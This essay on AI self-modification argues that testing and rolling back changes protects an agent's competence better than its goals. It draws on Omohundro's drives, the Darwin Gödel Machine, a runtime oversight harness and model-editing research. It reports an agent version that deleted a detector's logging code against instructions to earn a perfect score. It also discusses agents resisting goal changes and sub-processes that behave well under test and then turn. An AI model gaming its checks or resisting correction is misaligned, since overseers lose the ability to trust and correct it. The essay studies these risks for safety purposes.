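# Copying, testing and rolling back AI self-modifications: why this protects competence better than goals

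## The argument and the ideas behind it

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own software, learned parameters or hardware. It worries people who study AI safety because a system that can redesign itself might become far more capable than its makers planned, and might also end up pursuing goals they never gave it. But a program, unlike a person considering brain surgery, can save its current state, test the change on a copy, and return to the saved state if the copy does worse. On one view, this precaution makes damage to the system's abilities manageable, and most of the remaining danger lies in changes to its goals.

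An agent's final goal is whatever it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Its competence, or capability, is how well it achieves whatever it is pursuing. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the agent or someone else can restore, and a rollback is restoring a checkpoint after the agent has adopted a change. The original is the agent before the change, and the candidate is the modified copy being tested. A sandbox is a closed environment where the candidate can act without affecting the outside world.

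Suppose an agent's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this literature that Bostrom (2012) used in *The Superintelligent Will* alongside counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The agent runs a factory, orders the wire and schedules the machines, planning one week ahead. It has now designed a planner that looks a year ahead. To install it, the agent must rewrite the code that predicts the results of its actions and ranks them, and the rewrite could go wrong in two ways. The new planner might mispredict deliveries and leave machines idle, which would damage the agent's competence. Or it might rank plans by the number of objects that the factory's camera registers as paperclips, which would change the agent's goal, even though the camera's count and the true count agree in a well-run factory.

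### Why improve, and why keep the goal

The usual starting point is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to improve themselves. He explained the reasoning most plainly in a March 2008 talk, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a gain in the efficiency of its algorithms, or in how fast it learns, helps for as long as the agent runs. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the agent has to do the work of finding and installing such an improvement only once, which is a reason to do it early. The paperclip agent has a reason to adopt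 the year-ahead planner even if it doesn't care about good planning as such, because that planner would get more paperclips out of the same wire, this year and every year after.

Permanence also makes mistakes more serious. Omohundro warned in the talk that if a system makes a change which "subtly changes its goals", it might behave very badly, from its current perspective, throughout its entire future. He therefore expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves and to build a detailed model of how they work. He also expected them to make their goals explicit. The makers of a system may have left its goal implicit in an algorithm, but a system that expects to modify itself again needs the goal in a form that later versions can recognise and serve.

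An agent has reason to keep its goal because it evaluates the future by the goal it has now. If an agent that values paperclips switched to valuing staples, it might succeed by its new standard. But it makes the decision while it still values paperclips, and a future full of staples contains very few of them. Omohundro explained this using a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and called this function the most precious part of a system. In his example, a chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

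Let V(c, g) be the number of paperclips that the present agent expects if its successor has competence c and final goal g, and let p be the goal of making paperclips. If the successor has a higher competence c⁺ and the same goal, V(c⁺, p) > V(c, p), which gives the agent a reason to upgrade. If the successor has the same competence and some other goal g, V(c, g) ≤ V(c, p), because an equally competent agent with another goal will make at most as many paperclips. If the successor is a better planner with a different goal, V(c⁺, g) can be far below V(c, p). It can fall further as c⁺ rises, because a more capable successor that needs the wire for another purpose will be better at getting it. The legal scholar Peter Salib has used this kind of worry to argue that an AI might not want to improve itself at all.

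In the talk, Omohundro listed three exceptions to the inequality for goals. First, an agent's goal might refer to its own stored goal, so that rewriting the stored goal fulfils it; he thought this case obscure and the design unlikely. Second, storing a rarely used part of the goal might take more resources than that part is worth. Third, an agent in a conflict might gain by acquiring a desire to retaliate even at its own detriment and letting its rivals see it, which would make its threat credible. Omohundro's later paper adds an agent so poor that it accepts payment for making the promotion of a marketer's products one of its goals. All these agents change their goals on purpose, after weighing the consequences. The planner upgrade could cause a change that nobody intended, and an agent outside such special circumstances still has the same reason to avoid it.

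I would not put the same trust in the picture of the agent itself.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, but trained systems may be messier. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers agents built by gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step. On reflection, such an agent would likely find that its brain-state is not quite what it would like, and it would use its existing preferences to choose what to change. It still has a reason to protect those preferences. But it may be unclear which of its tendencies are part of its final goal and which are flaws to fix, so it may also be unclear what a test of the candidate's goal should look for.

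### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

Bostrom generalised the reasoning about drives into the instrumental convergence thesis: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes cognitive enhancement, keeping one's final goals unaltered ("goal-content integrity"), self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent with reliable expert advice, which may have little use for more intelligence of its own, particularly if that intelligence takes a lot of resources to acquire.

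The orthogonality thesis, from the same paper, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is close to competence as defined above. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and he noted that it does not make it easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal. For an upgrade, the thesis means that a candidate's excellent planning does not by itself show what goal the planning serves. It does not mean that a new planner is likely to disturb the goal. That likelihood depends on how the agent's builders, or the agent itself, put the planner together.

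### Testing on copies

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes the procedure of copying and testing in a survey of the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. The survey covers both artificial general intelligences, which engineers would design, and uploads, which would be human minds transferred to software. Either kind could create thousands or even millions of copies of itself to see what various modifications do. It could test each copy intensively over an extended period, then delete those whose modifications proved harmful or neutral to make room for others.

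Sotala warned that some modifications could produce "unseen long-term problems". He proposed long and intensive testing in response, and presented the result as an estimate of a modification's effects. The warning applies to competence as much as to goals. If the year-ahead planner runs the machines so hard that they fail in their third year, it will still score excellently in a sandbox trial that covers two simulated years.

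On motivation Sotala was more guarded. He described wireheading, in which a mind modifies itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An upload distressed by the death of its friends might, for instance, give itself the delusion that they are still alive. Once a mind has done this it may no longer want to repair itself. Even without wireheading, a mind that alters its motivations may become worse at pursuing its original goals. He offered two ways to guard against that:

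- The mind could try to prove formally that a proposed change leaves its current goals as they are.
- It could make modified copies and subject them to an intensive testing regimen.

He took the testing proposal from Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman also proposed replacing each working copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, according to the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*.

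A proof would give stronger assurance than tests, but it needs a precise statement of the goal and a precise account of how the agent's parts produce its behaviour. For the paperclip agent, that means a definition of "paperclip" that the old and new planners share. Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that an agent which changes its ontology, the set of categories in which it describes the world, may have to translate its goal into the new categories. A planner with a new model of the factory could make such a translation necessary. Sotala allowed that minds may turn out to be hard to understand, with overall behaviour that nobody can derive from the interactions of the parts. Self-improvement could then still proceed, more slowly, through systematic exploration of related designs, but proof would be of little help and the agent would have to rely on tests.

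Sotala supplies the procedure and recommends testing for both competence and goals. He does not claim that tests protect goals less well than competence, so that claim needs a separate argument.

### The argument in numbered form

Both sides of the contrast appear in a discussion of the post *Another take on agent foundations* on the forum LessWrong. One participant thought that a harmful change to some component would probably degrade an AI's performance without drastically changing its behaviour, and that the AI would remain competent enough to notice and undo the change. In this participant's view, a sensible AI would first test the change on a copy in a sandbox. Another participant replied that a change might affect the AI's values when the AI expected it to affect only its actions. The AI might count on its future self to be disappointed with a bad result and fix the bug, without realising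 that the change would remove the disappointment.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent can try a proposed change on a copy of itself before adopting it.
2. If the change damages the copy's competence, tests of the copy will show the damage.
3. If damage to competence gets past the tests, restoring a checkpoint will undo it.
4. If the change alters the copy's final goal, the tests may show nothing.
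5. So the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and rollback have done their work, falls mainly on the agent's goals.

Premise 1 is empirical. Software is easy to copy, but the agent also needs enough hardware to run the copies and a sandbox similar enough to the world for the test results to apply outside it.

Premise 2 rests partly on the meaning of competence. Competence is success at what the agent is trying to do, so a test made up of such tasks samples competence directly. Whether the sample is broad enough and the trial long enough is an empirical question, and Sotala's caveat shows that "will show" is too strong. A defender of the argument can weaken it to "will usually show" and rely on rollback for the cases the test misses.

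Rollback is partly a technical matter, since the checkpoint has to be complete and somebody has to be able to restore it. *Another take on agent foundations* discusses Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that, in one participant's words, could and did "give itself cancer". Its programmer had to notice that it had died and restart it. The damage was obvious and reversible, as premises 2 and 3 require, but the program could not reverse it on its own. Premise 3 also raises the conceptual question of whether the agent has a reason to roll back. A paperclip agent whose new planner leaves machines idle still aims at paperclips, so if it can tell what has gone wrong, it has a reason to restore the old planner. An agent that now ranks plans by the camera's count has no such reason, and by Omohundro's reasoning about goals, it has a reason to resist.

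Premise 4 describes a conceptual possibility. Two agents with different final goals can do the same things in a given set of situations. Instrumental convergence makes this easier to imagine, since both may need wire, machines and good forecasts. How often real modifications produce such a pair is an empirical question. The premise also has to be about subtle changes, because an obvious one, such as a candidate starting to unbend paperclips, would fail within the first hour of sandbox testing. The forum participants considered a system with two sign errors that cancel out, so that correcting only one would make the system work against its purpose. The participant who favoured testing answered that anyone would notice this immediately and either restore the version with both errors or find the remaining error.

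Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the remaining risk is mainly to goals. That depends on how the risk to goals compares with the risk to competence. Each risk depends on how often a change does that kind of damage, how often the damage escapes both testing and rollback, and how much harm it then does. If an upgrade to planning almost never alters the goal, most of the remaining risk could still be to competence, even if every altered goal would pass every test. The real disagreement in *Another take on agent foundations* was over this comparison. The defender of testing cited machine learning bugs that make a system learn less efficiently but leave its behaviour broadly on course. One was in OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, whose bots received a negative reward for reaching level 25. This is some evidence that ordinary errors degrade a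 system more often than they redirect it, though it comes from a system that people were watching and correcting, and whose objective they had written down.

The other side worried mainly about what the participants called daemons, rather than about goals drifting at random. Daemons are processes inside a system that have their own aims, perform their assigned task well to gain influence, and later turn against the system. If self-modification tends to produce them, altered goals would be more common than experience with ordinary bugs suggests, and one should expect daemons to perform well in the sandbox.

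## How an agent copies, tests and reverses a change

The paperclip agent can test its year-ahead planner on a copy of itself before putting the planner in charge of the factory. The procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode.

```
checkpoint = save(original)
candidate  = copy(checkpoint)
apply(change, candidate)

for each test:
    old_score[test] = run(copy(checkpoint), test, sandbox)
    new_score[test] = run(copy(candidate), test, sandbox)

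if gate(old_score, new_score) accepts:
    put candidate in service
    keep checkpoint
    if something that used to work stops working:
        restore(checkpoint)
else:
    delete candidate        # the original stays in service
```

The agent gives both versions the same tests because it can judge a result such as 900 paperclips a day only by comparing it with the old planner's output in the same simulated factory. Each test starts from a fresh copy because an agent with a memory changes as it works. A candidate that kept its memory between tests would reach the tenth with experience that the deployed version will not have.

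The gate is the rule or system that decides from the test results whether the candidate replaces the original. A simple gate accepts any candidate with a higher average score. This can let through a regression, which is engineers' term for the loss of something the original could do, because the average can rise even when one skill disappears. Scores also vary from run to run, so a small difference may be luck.

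The agent keeps the checkpoint even after it accepts the candidate, because some damage appears only in use, such as machines that wear out in their third year.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

The state of a neural network on its own is almost entirely its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. An agent has more parts, and changing any of them can alter what it does.

| Part of the state | In the paperclip agent | If the checkpoint leaves it out |
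|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network that forecasts deliveries | The old forecasts are lost |
| Code | The planner and the program that calls it | The old network runs inside the new planner |
| Instructions | Standing text such as a limit on machine speed | An edited limit survives the rollback |
| Memory | Delivery records and notes on suppliers | Notes that the new planner wrote steer the old one |
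| Tools | The camera, the ordering system and access to both | An altered camera count still feeds the restored agent |

A checkpoint of weights alone saves only the first row. Restoring it would undo nothing in the two systems that the rest of this section describes, because both leave the weights of their language models fixed and change the code or instructions around them.

An agent cannot save everything it depends on. For the first of the two systems, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the agent's code and stored variants as changeable state, and treats calls to the language model, the software repositories it works on and test feedback as outside resources. The agent reaches its language model through the provider's interface, so a saved copy of the code will behave as it used to only while the provider still serves the same model.

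An agent that reverses a change must also decide whether to restore its old memory. If the paperclip agent returns to its old planner after three months, a complete restore erases three months of delivery records. Restoring only the planner keeps those records, including any errors the faulty planner put in them. Neither option recovers wire the agent has already used.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

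In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests, arguing that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system is beneficial.

The system is an agent that writes software, so improving its own code is the same kind of task as those in its tests. It starts with a language model and tools for running shell commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, and the resulting child takes a coding benchmark. The main runs lasted 80 rounds, in a sandbox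 with time limits. They used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages.

To enter the archive, a child agent only has to run and still be able to edit code, even if it scores below its parent. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the children met this standard. Nearly half of the attempted self-improvements therefore produced an agent that didn't run or could no longer edit code, and a trial of ten tasks was enough to show this.

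Scores matter at the next stage, the choice of parents. An agent that solves a share a of the benchmark and already has n working children is chosen with a probability proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be picked next. This weighting is meant to keep mediocre versions available in case one of them contains a useful idea.

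Keeping an archive of earlier agents seems to have helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have discarded both. The full system raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%. A variant that always built on the current best agent reached 39.7%, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. The gap between the full system and this last variant comes closest to measuring how much checkpoints help competence, although some of it may come from the archive letting the search branch, not from undoing mistakes. A single SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. The repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report were on the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

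A worse version does no harm in an archive, because nobody relies on it. The paperclip agent, however, relies on its active version to run a factory. It could use a lax standard to decide which candidates to develop further, but it would need a much stricter one to decide which candidate takes over.

The Polyglot results also show why the final choice needs tests that were not used in the search. On the 50 tasks that guided selection, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same agent rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the apparent gain probably came from picking the version that happened to suit those 50 tasks, but most of it remained on the full benchmark. Some improvements also carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although Polyglot was not used in its development. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,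 it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The improvements in the agent developed on Polyglot carried over less well. With the same newer model, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

### A perfect score without a solution

When its context grew very long, the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text, without running anything. In one case it produced a detailed log showing that six software tests had passed, though it had run none of them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, adds that such logs became part of the agent's context, so it later proceeded as if its code had passed the tests.

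Zhang and colleagues set the system to work on this fault. They had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version could earn up to one point for avoiding imitations and, if it avoided them all, up to one more for actually using tools. Scores were averaged over three tasks. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent because they had found that it gamed the score more often when it could see the code.

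The run lasted 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting imitated tool calls from the output. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector had nothing to find even if the model still invented tool output.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that version 114 had a different goal from version 96. Both used the same frozen language model, and both came out of a search for a higher score. The case counts against the premise that tests will reveal damage to competence. The test meant to measure whether a fault was gone indicated that it was, and a gate that took the highest score would have selected the version that still had the fault.

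The researchers caught the cheating by reading the change, which the archive had preserved. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect, but that preventing such cheating needs more work. Detection was easy partly because the change was a few lines of Python, and a reviewer could not have read a change to a neural network's weights in the same way.

### What the successors changed

Several systems have since changed the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places directly after the Darwin Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across tasks and lines of descent before each edit, whereas earlier systems based an edit on one agent's attempt at one task, usually a failed one.

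Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system that reached 78.3% on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, but that system ran on a different language model, so its score is weak evidence about the search procedure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out a more general problem with such results, which is that gains at the end of a run don't show whether any single edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it. An agent deciding whether to adopt a particular planner needs evidence about that planner specifically.

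Others have made the gate stricter. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept an edit only with statistical evidence that it improves a specified objective, and they limit the total risk of wrong acceptances over the whole series of edits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) similarly gives round k a share of the total error budget proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), so the shares add up to a fixed total however many edits the agent proposes. When the evidence is unclear, the gate rejects the edit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a reason for such caution. An agent that can keep enlarging its own set of candidates will eventually find one that does well on the test data by chance, unless that set stays small relative to the data. The AIDE² system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which should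 make the evaluation harder to game.

The third kind of change gives the agent more of itself to edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turned a failure into an instruction for the next modification, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step part of the editable program. This brought no advantage in coding, where the new system reached 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark against the original's 30.7%, but it helped in other fields. On held-out tests of predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the new system's median score was 0.71, against zero for the original and 0.59 for a version that people had adapted to the task by hand. The difference from the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement came only from learning the required answer format, without which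 the starting agent scored zero.

In that study's main experiments, the agent could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers let it try to improve how parents were chosen only in a preliminary experiment.

### The Self-Healing Harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for a better agent before anyone uses it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that is already in use and keeps revising its own instructions. The agent writes rules for itself, and a separate program, the Harness, controls which ones become permanent.

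The Harness scores the agent's progress after every turn. It flags a possible problem if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best value so far, or if ten scores in a row bring no real gain while the best is still under 0.5. The session counts as evidence only if a second set of measurements confirms that something went wrong. The agent can then review what happened and write a rule meant to keep it from happening again, such as verifying a file's path before any destructive action.

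To test the rule, the Harness replays up to three sessions in which the failure occurred and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had done well on at least some measures. For each session s and each metric j, such as task completion or the correctness of tool calls, it computes

Δ_j(s) = score with the new rule − score recorded originally.

The rule becomes permanent if it meets two conditions:

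- On at least one of the failed sessions, the metric that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05.
- On every replayed session, no metric falls by 0.05 or more.

The second condition overrides the first. Suppose the rule about file paths raises the target metric by 0.30, but the extra checking makes the agent run out of time on a protected session. The Harness rejects the rule because task completion on that session drops from 0.90 to 0.80.

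When replay isn't possible, the fallback is a forward trial. The rule stays in force for the next three sessions and passes if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. This test is much weaker than replay. It has no protected sessions, and when there is no earlier record, the Harness uses an earlier failure rate of 100%, so a rule passes unless the failure recurs in all three sessions. The trial also runs in live use, without a sandbox.

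The evaluation tested four language models on four sets of tasks (phone-style apps and their programming interfaces, command-line work, airline customer service and retail customer service), with and without the Harness, for 16 matched pairs of runs. The task-completion score was higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, but usually by very little, and only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

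The figures on rejected rules are more informative about competence. Across the 16 runs with the Harness, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which 1,244 became permanent and 1,062 did not. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, or 55%, the rule had improved the failure that prompted it but made something worse that had worked before. In the other 172, it had not helped at all. Replay also approved 420 rules, so the 211 were about a quarter of all the proposals it decided. A gate that checked only whether the original problem had improved would have approved all 211.

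This is good evidence that regressions from self-modification are common and that even a small test aimed at them will find many, but it doesn't show how many there were. Each test used at most two protected sessions, chosen without regard to what the rule was about, so damage to anything else went unseen. Some of the 211 may also be false alarms, since the agents behave differently from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues did not check whether a second replay would have the same result. About two-thirds of the permanent rules got in through the forward trial. The Harness rejected nothing on the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible.

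The comparison also does not isolate the gate's effect. That would require a third set of runs in which the agent's rules took effect immediately, without a test. The researchers designed these runs but did not carry them out.

Rules that pass one at a time can still do harm together. With one of the models on the app tasks, the advantage over the plain agent fell steadily from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, as the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though every rule had passed its own test. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or there may have been too many for the model to attend to.

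The Harness has a second check for this kind of problem, which replays every stored case under all the active rules. It could not have detected this decline, because the stored cases came only from past failures and the check flags drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, while this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. The agent could fix such a decline by rolling back the whole rule set, but it would first have to notice the decline.

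Tayebati and colleagues write that their gate's check on the accumulated rules shows "non-regression in measured reliability rather than value alignment", and they describe the test of individual rules in much the same terms. The metrics record whether the agent completed its tasks and used its tools correctly. A developer could add a measure of safety or of respect for permissions, and the same mechanism would protect that quality too, but only to the extent that the measure captured it.

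They also assume that the agent is not adversarial. It has no access to the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of approved rules. The Harness does not protect against an agent that gets around these limits, keeps its behaviour outside the rules, manipulates the evaluator, or proposes a change whose harm does not show up in any of the metrics. The paperclip agent's faulty planner could propose such a change without any intent to deceive. If the tests count paperclips through the factory's camera, a planner that maximises the camera's count will show no regression.

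## How well tests catch damage to competence

A hand count in the warehouse would be a better test than the camera's count, because the number of boxes on the shelves doesn't depend on the planner's predictions or its goal. Tests of competence can usually rely on facts like this. Two people who want the agent to do entirely different things will still agree on whether a delivery arrived on Tuesday.

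The agent can grade a candidate's competence without knowing what the candidate wants. It could hold back last year's delivery records, give its current planner and the candidate the data from earlier years, and compare their forecasts with the held-back records. A candidate might forecast badly on purpose, but it can't forecast well on hundreds of unseen deliveries unless it has the ability or has obtained the answers. If only its competence has changed, it has no motive to hide the damage. After the agent adopts the change, every late delivery gives it new evidence about the forecasts, though not about whether paperclips are worth making.

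Some abilities take longer to grade. The agent can check a weekly forecast after seven days, but it has to wait a year to see the full results of a year-ahead plan. Testing the plan on old records is a fair substitute only if next year's suppliers behave like last year's. Even when there are plenty of answers, the agent has to decide how many to check.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the original succeeds at a share p₁ of the tasks it might face and the candidate at a smaller share p₂. Each version attempts its own random sample of n tasks. To detect the difference, the agent needs roughly

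n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per version. The terms in square brackets measure how much the scores vary by luck. The value of z_α depends on how often the agent will tolerate a false alarm when the two versions are equally good, and it is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z_β depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real drop of the given size, and it is 0.842 for 80% power. With these choices the first factor is about 6.18. For an original that succeeds at 80% of its tasks, the formula gives these sample sizes:

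| Candidate's success rate | Drop | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | about 230 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 860 |
| 78% | 2 points | about 5,100 |
| 79% | 1 point | about 20,000 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks, because the formula divides by the square of the drop. With 50 tasks per version, the number the Darwin Gödel Machine used to guide its search on Polyglot, an agent could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it was about 22 points or more.

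Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the original succeeds and the candidate fails on 3% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 1%. The candidate's net loss is 2 percentage points, but the versions disagree on only 4% of tasks, so about 600 shared tasks would reveal the loss. The reduction is smaller if an agent's results vary from run to run, because even two identical versions would then disagree on many tasks.

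The gate also needs a policy for inconclusive results. If it rejects a candidate only when the score drops by a statistically significant amount, short tests favour acceptance. In a test of ten tasks, it would accept a candidate that solved five when the original solved eight. A stricter gate accepts a candidate only if the test shows that it is less than, say, 2 points worse than the original. Both versions would need to attempt about 4,900 tasks each for an equally good candidate to have an 80% chance of passing, so a short test usually leads to rejection.

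Small losses can also add up. If ten successive upgrades each lowered the agent's score by 1 point, the agent would need about 20,000 tasks to detect any one of those losses. It could detect the combined 10-point loss with about 230 tasks by comparing its latest version with the checkpoint from ten upgrades earlier. This is a reason to keep old checkpoints even when the agent has no plan to restore them.

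A suite can also miss a rarely used skill altogether. If a share p of all tasks requires the skill, the chance that a random suite of n tasks includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one task in 10,000 requires a skill, the chance that a suite of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks tests it at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. On about nine out of ten such suites, a candidate that had lost the skill entirely would get the same score as before. The agent would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of testing the skill at least once. Anyone who knows that the skill matters can add a task for it, so the formula applies mainly to skills that nobody thought of. For example, the paperclip agent may never have considered testing how its planner copes with a dock strike.

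### Damage that is hard to miss

Research on model editing shows what severe damage looks like. Model editing changes some of a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without retraining the whole model. As with self-modification, a small, targeted change can have effects far from its target, although in model editing people choose the edits.

Yang, Sun and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single edit can ruin a model. They used ROME, which rewrites the layer where a model appears to store a fact, to teach the language model GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text.

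To find other such cases cheaply, they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text that people have written. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it)).

The most damaging single edit to Llama2-7b raised its perplexity from 37 to 7,751. A model would have a perplexity of 37 if it gave every actual next token a probability of 1/37. The same edit reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 51% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing would give 50%, and from 68% to almost zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word. Fifty sentences were enough text to screen for damage this large.

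*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse with another editing method, KN. A single edit that changed less than 1% of the weights of LLaMA-1 (7B) cut its scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks tested, which ranged from arithmetic to summarising conversations. Almost any gate that tested the edited model would have rejected it.

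Yang and colleagues found that 85 single ROME edits from one standard dataset ruined GPT-J and 21 ruined Llama2-7b, a small fraction of the edits tested. Earlier researchers had missed these collapses, and Yang and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier studies tested only samples of edits or reported averages. An agent should therefore test each candidate, even if the method that produced it has a good record.

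Some tests also measured the wrong thing. A common test, called locality, checks whether an edited model still gives its old answers to unrelated questions. One ruined model had a perfect locality score despite a perplexity of 6,275, while another model scored zero on locality although its perplexity was normal. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the test's small number of questions and its simple task, completing a short text.

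Perplexity is less useful for detecting small losses. After 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row, Llama2-7b's perplexity had risen only from 37.3 to 37.5, but its score on a set of factual questions had fallen from 18.6% to 17.3%. That drop may be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 11,000 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answered the same ones. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for spotting drastic changes.

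### What newer editing methods preserve

By some measures, editing has since become much safer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied three editors that rescale the signals behind each edit using running statistics from all earlier edits. This keeps the weight changes moderate and reduces interference between them. With these editors, Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed close to its original level on most of five language tasks through 30,000 edits, while older methods damaged it rapidly.

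The number of edits matters because damage can take a long time to appear. In *HiEdit* (2026), models edited with the comparison methods lost general ability sharply after 5,000 edits, while those edited with the new method still performed comparably to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000. In the case studies in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), models edited with older methods often produced incoherent or unreadable text after runs of 5,000 and 15,000 edits. Testing such a model over its first hundred edits would be a poor guide to its state several thousand edits later.

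Whether a test catches damage still depends on which tasks it includes. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested editing on models trained for reasoning. Two older methods, ROME and RECT, lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 2.7 and 8.4 points after ten edits, and to nearly zero after a hundred. AlphaEdit, a newer method, left mathematics almost intact. But on one of these models, a series of AlphaEdit changes cut the score on unrelated facts from 15.5 to 8.0, a loss that a gate testing only mathematics would have missed.

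A good result on one model also doesn't guarantee the same result on another. In Ma and colleagues' tests on a standard question set, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right new answer 86% of the time after 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while Mistral-7B scored zero.

Ren and colleagues propose a reason why a small change to the weights can do so much harm. The activity inside a layer of the network varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activity by c_k along direction k, and the typical size of the activity in that direction is s_k, the relative change is

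R_k = |c_k| / s_k.

The same shift can be trivial where s_k is large and swamp the normal signal where s_k is small. In the experiments, larger relative changes were associated with worse performance for ROME, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91, but there was no statistically significant relationship for AlphaEdit. An agent could treat a large R_k as a warning, but it would still have to test what the candidate can do.

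### Going back to a checkpoint during training

Engineers who train language models watch the training loss, whose exponential is the perplexity on the training text. A sudden rise in the loss, called a loss spike, means the model has become worse at prediction.

The loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers went back to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before the spike, skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and continued. The loss did not spike again at the same point. They then trained on the suspect data from a different checkpoint and saw no spike, so the data alone did not cause the spikes. They seem to have come from a particular combination of data and model state.

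The PaLM team could reverse the damage without fully understanding it, which is much of the appeal of checkpoints. Testing the procedure on a smaller copy would not have warned them, because the smaller PaLM models had no such loss spikes. They had to watch the full-sized run, where they could detect the damage because it was large and the loss was available at every step.

### Damage that got past the tests

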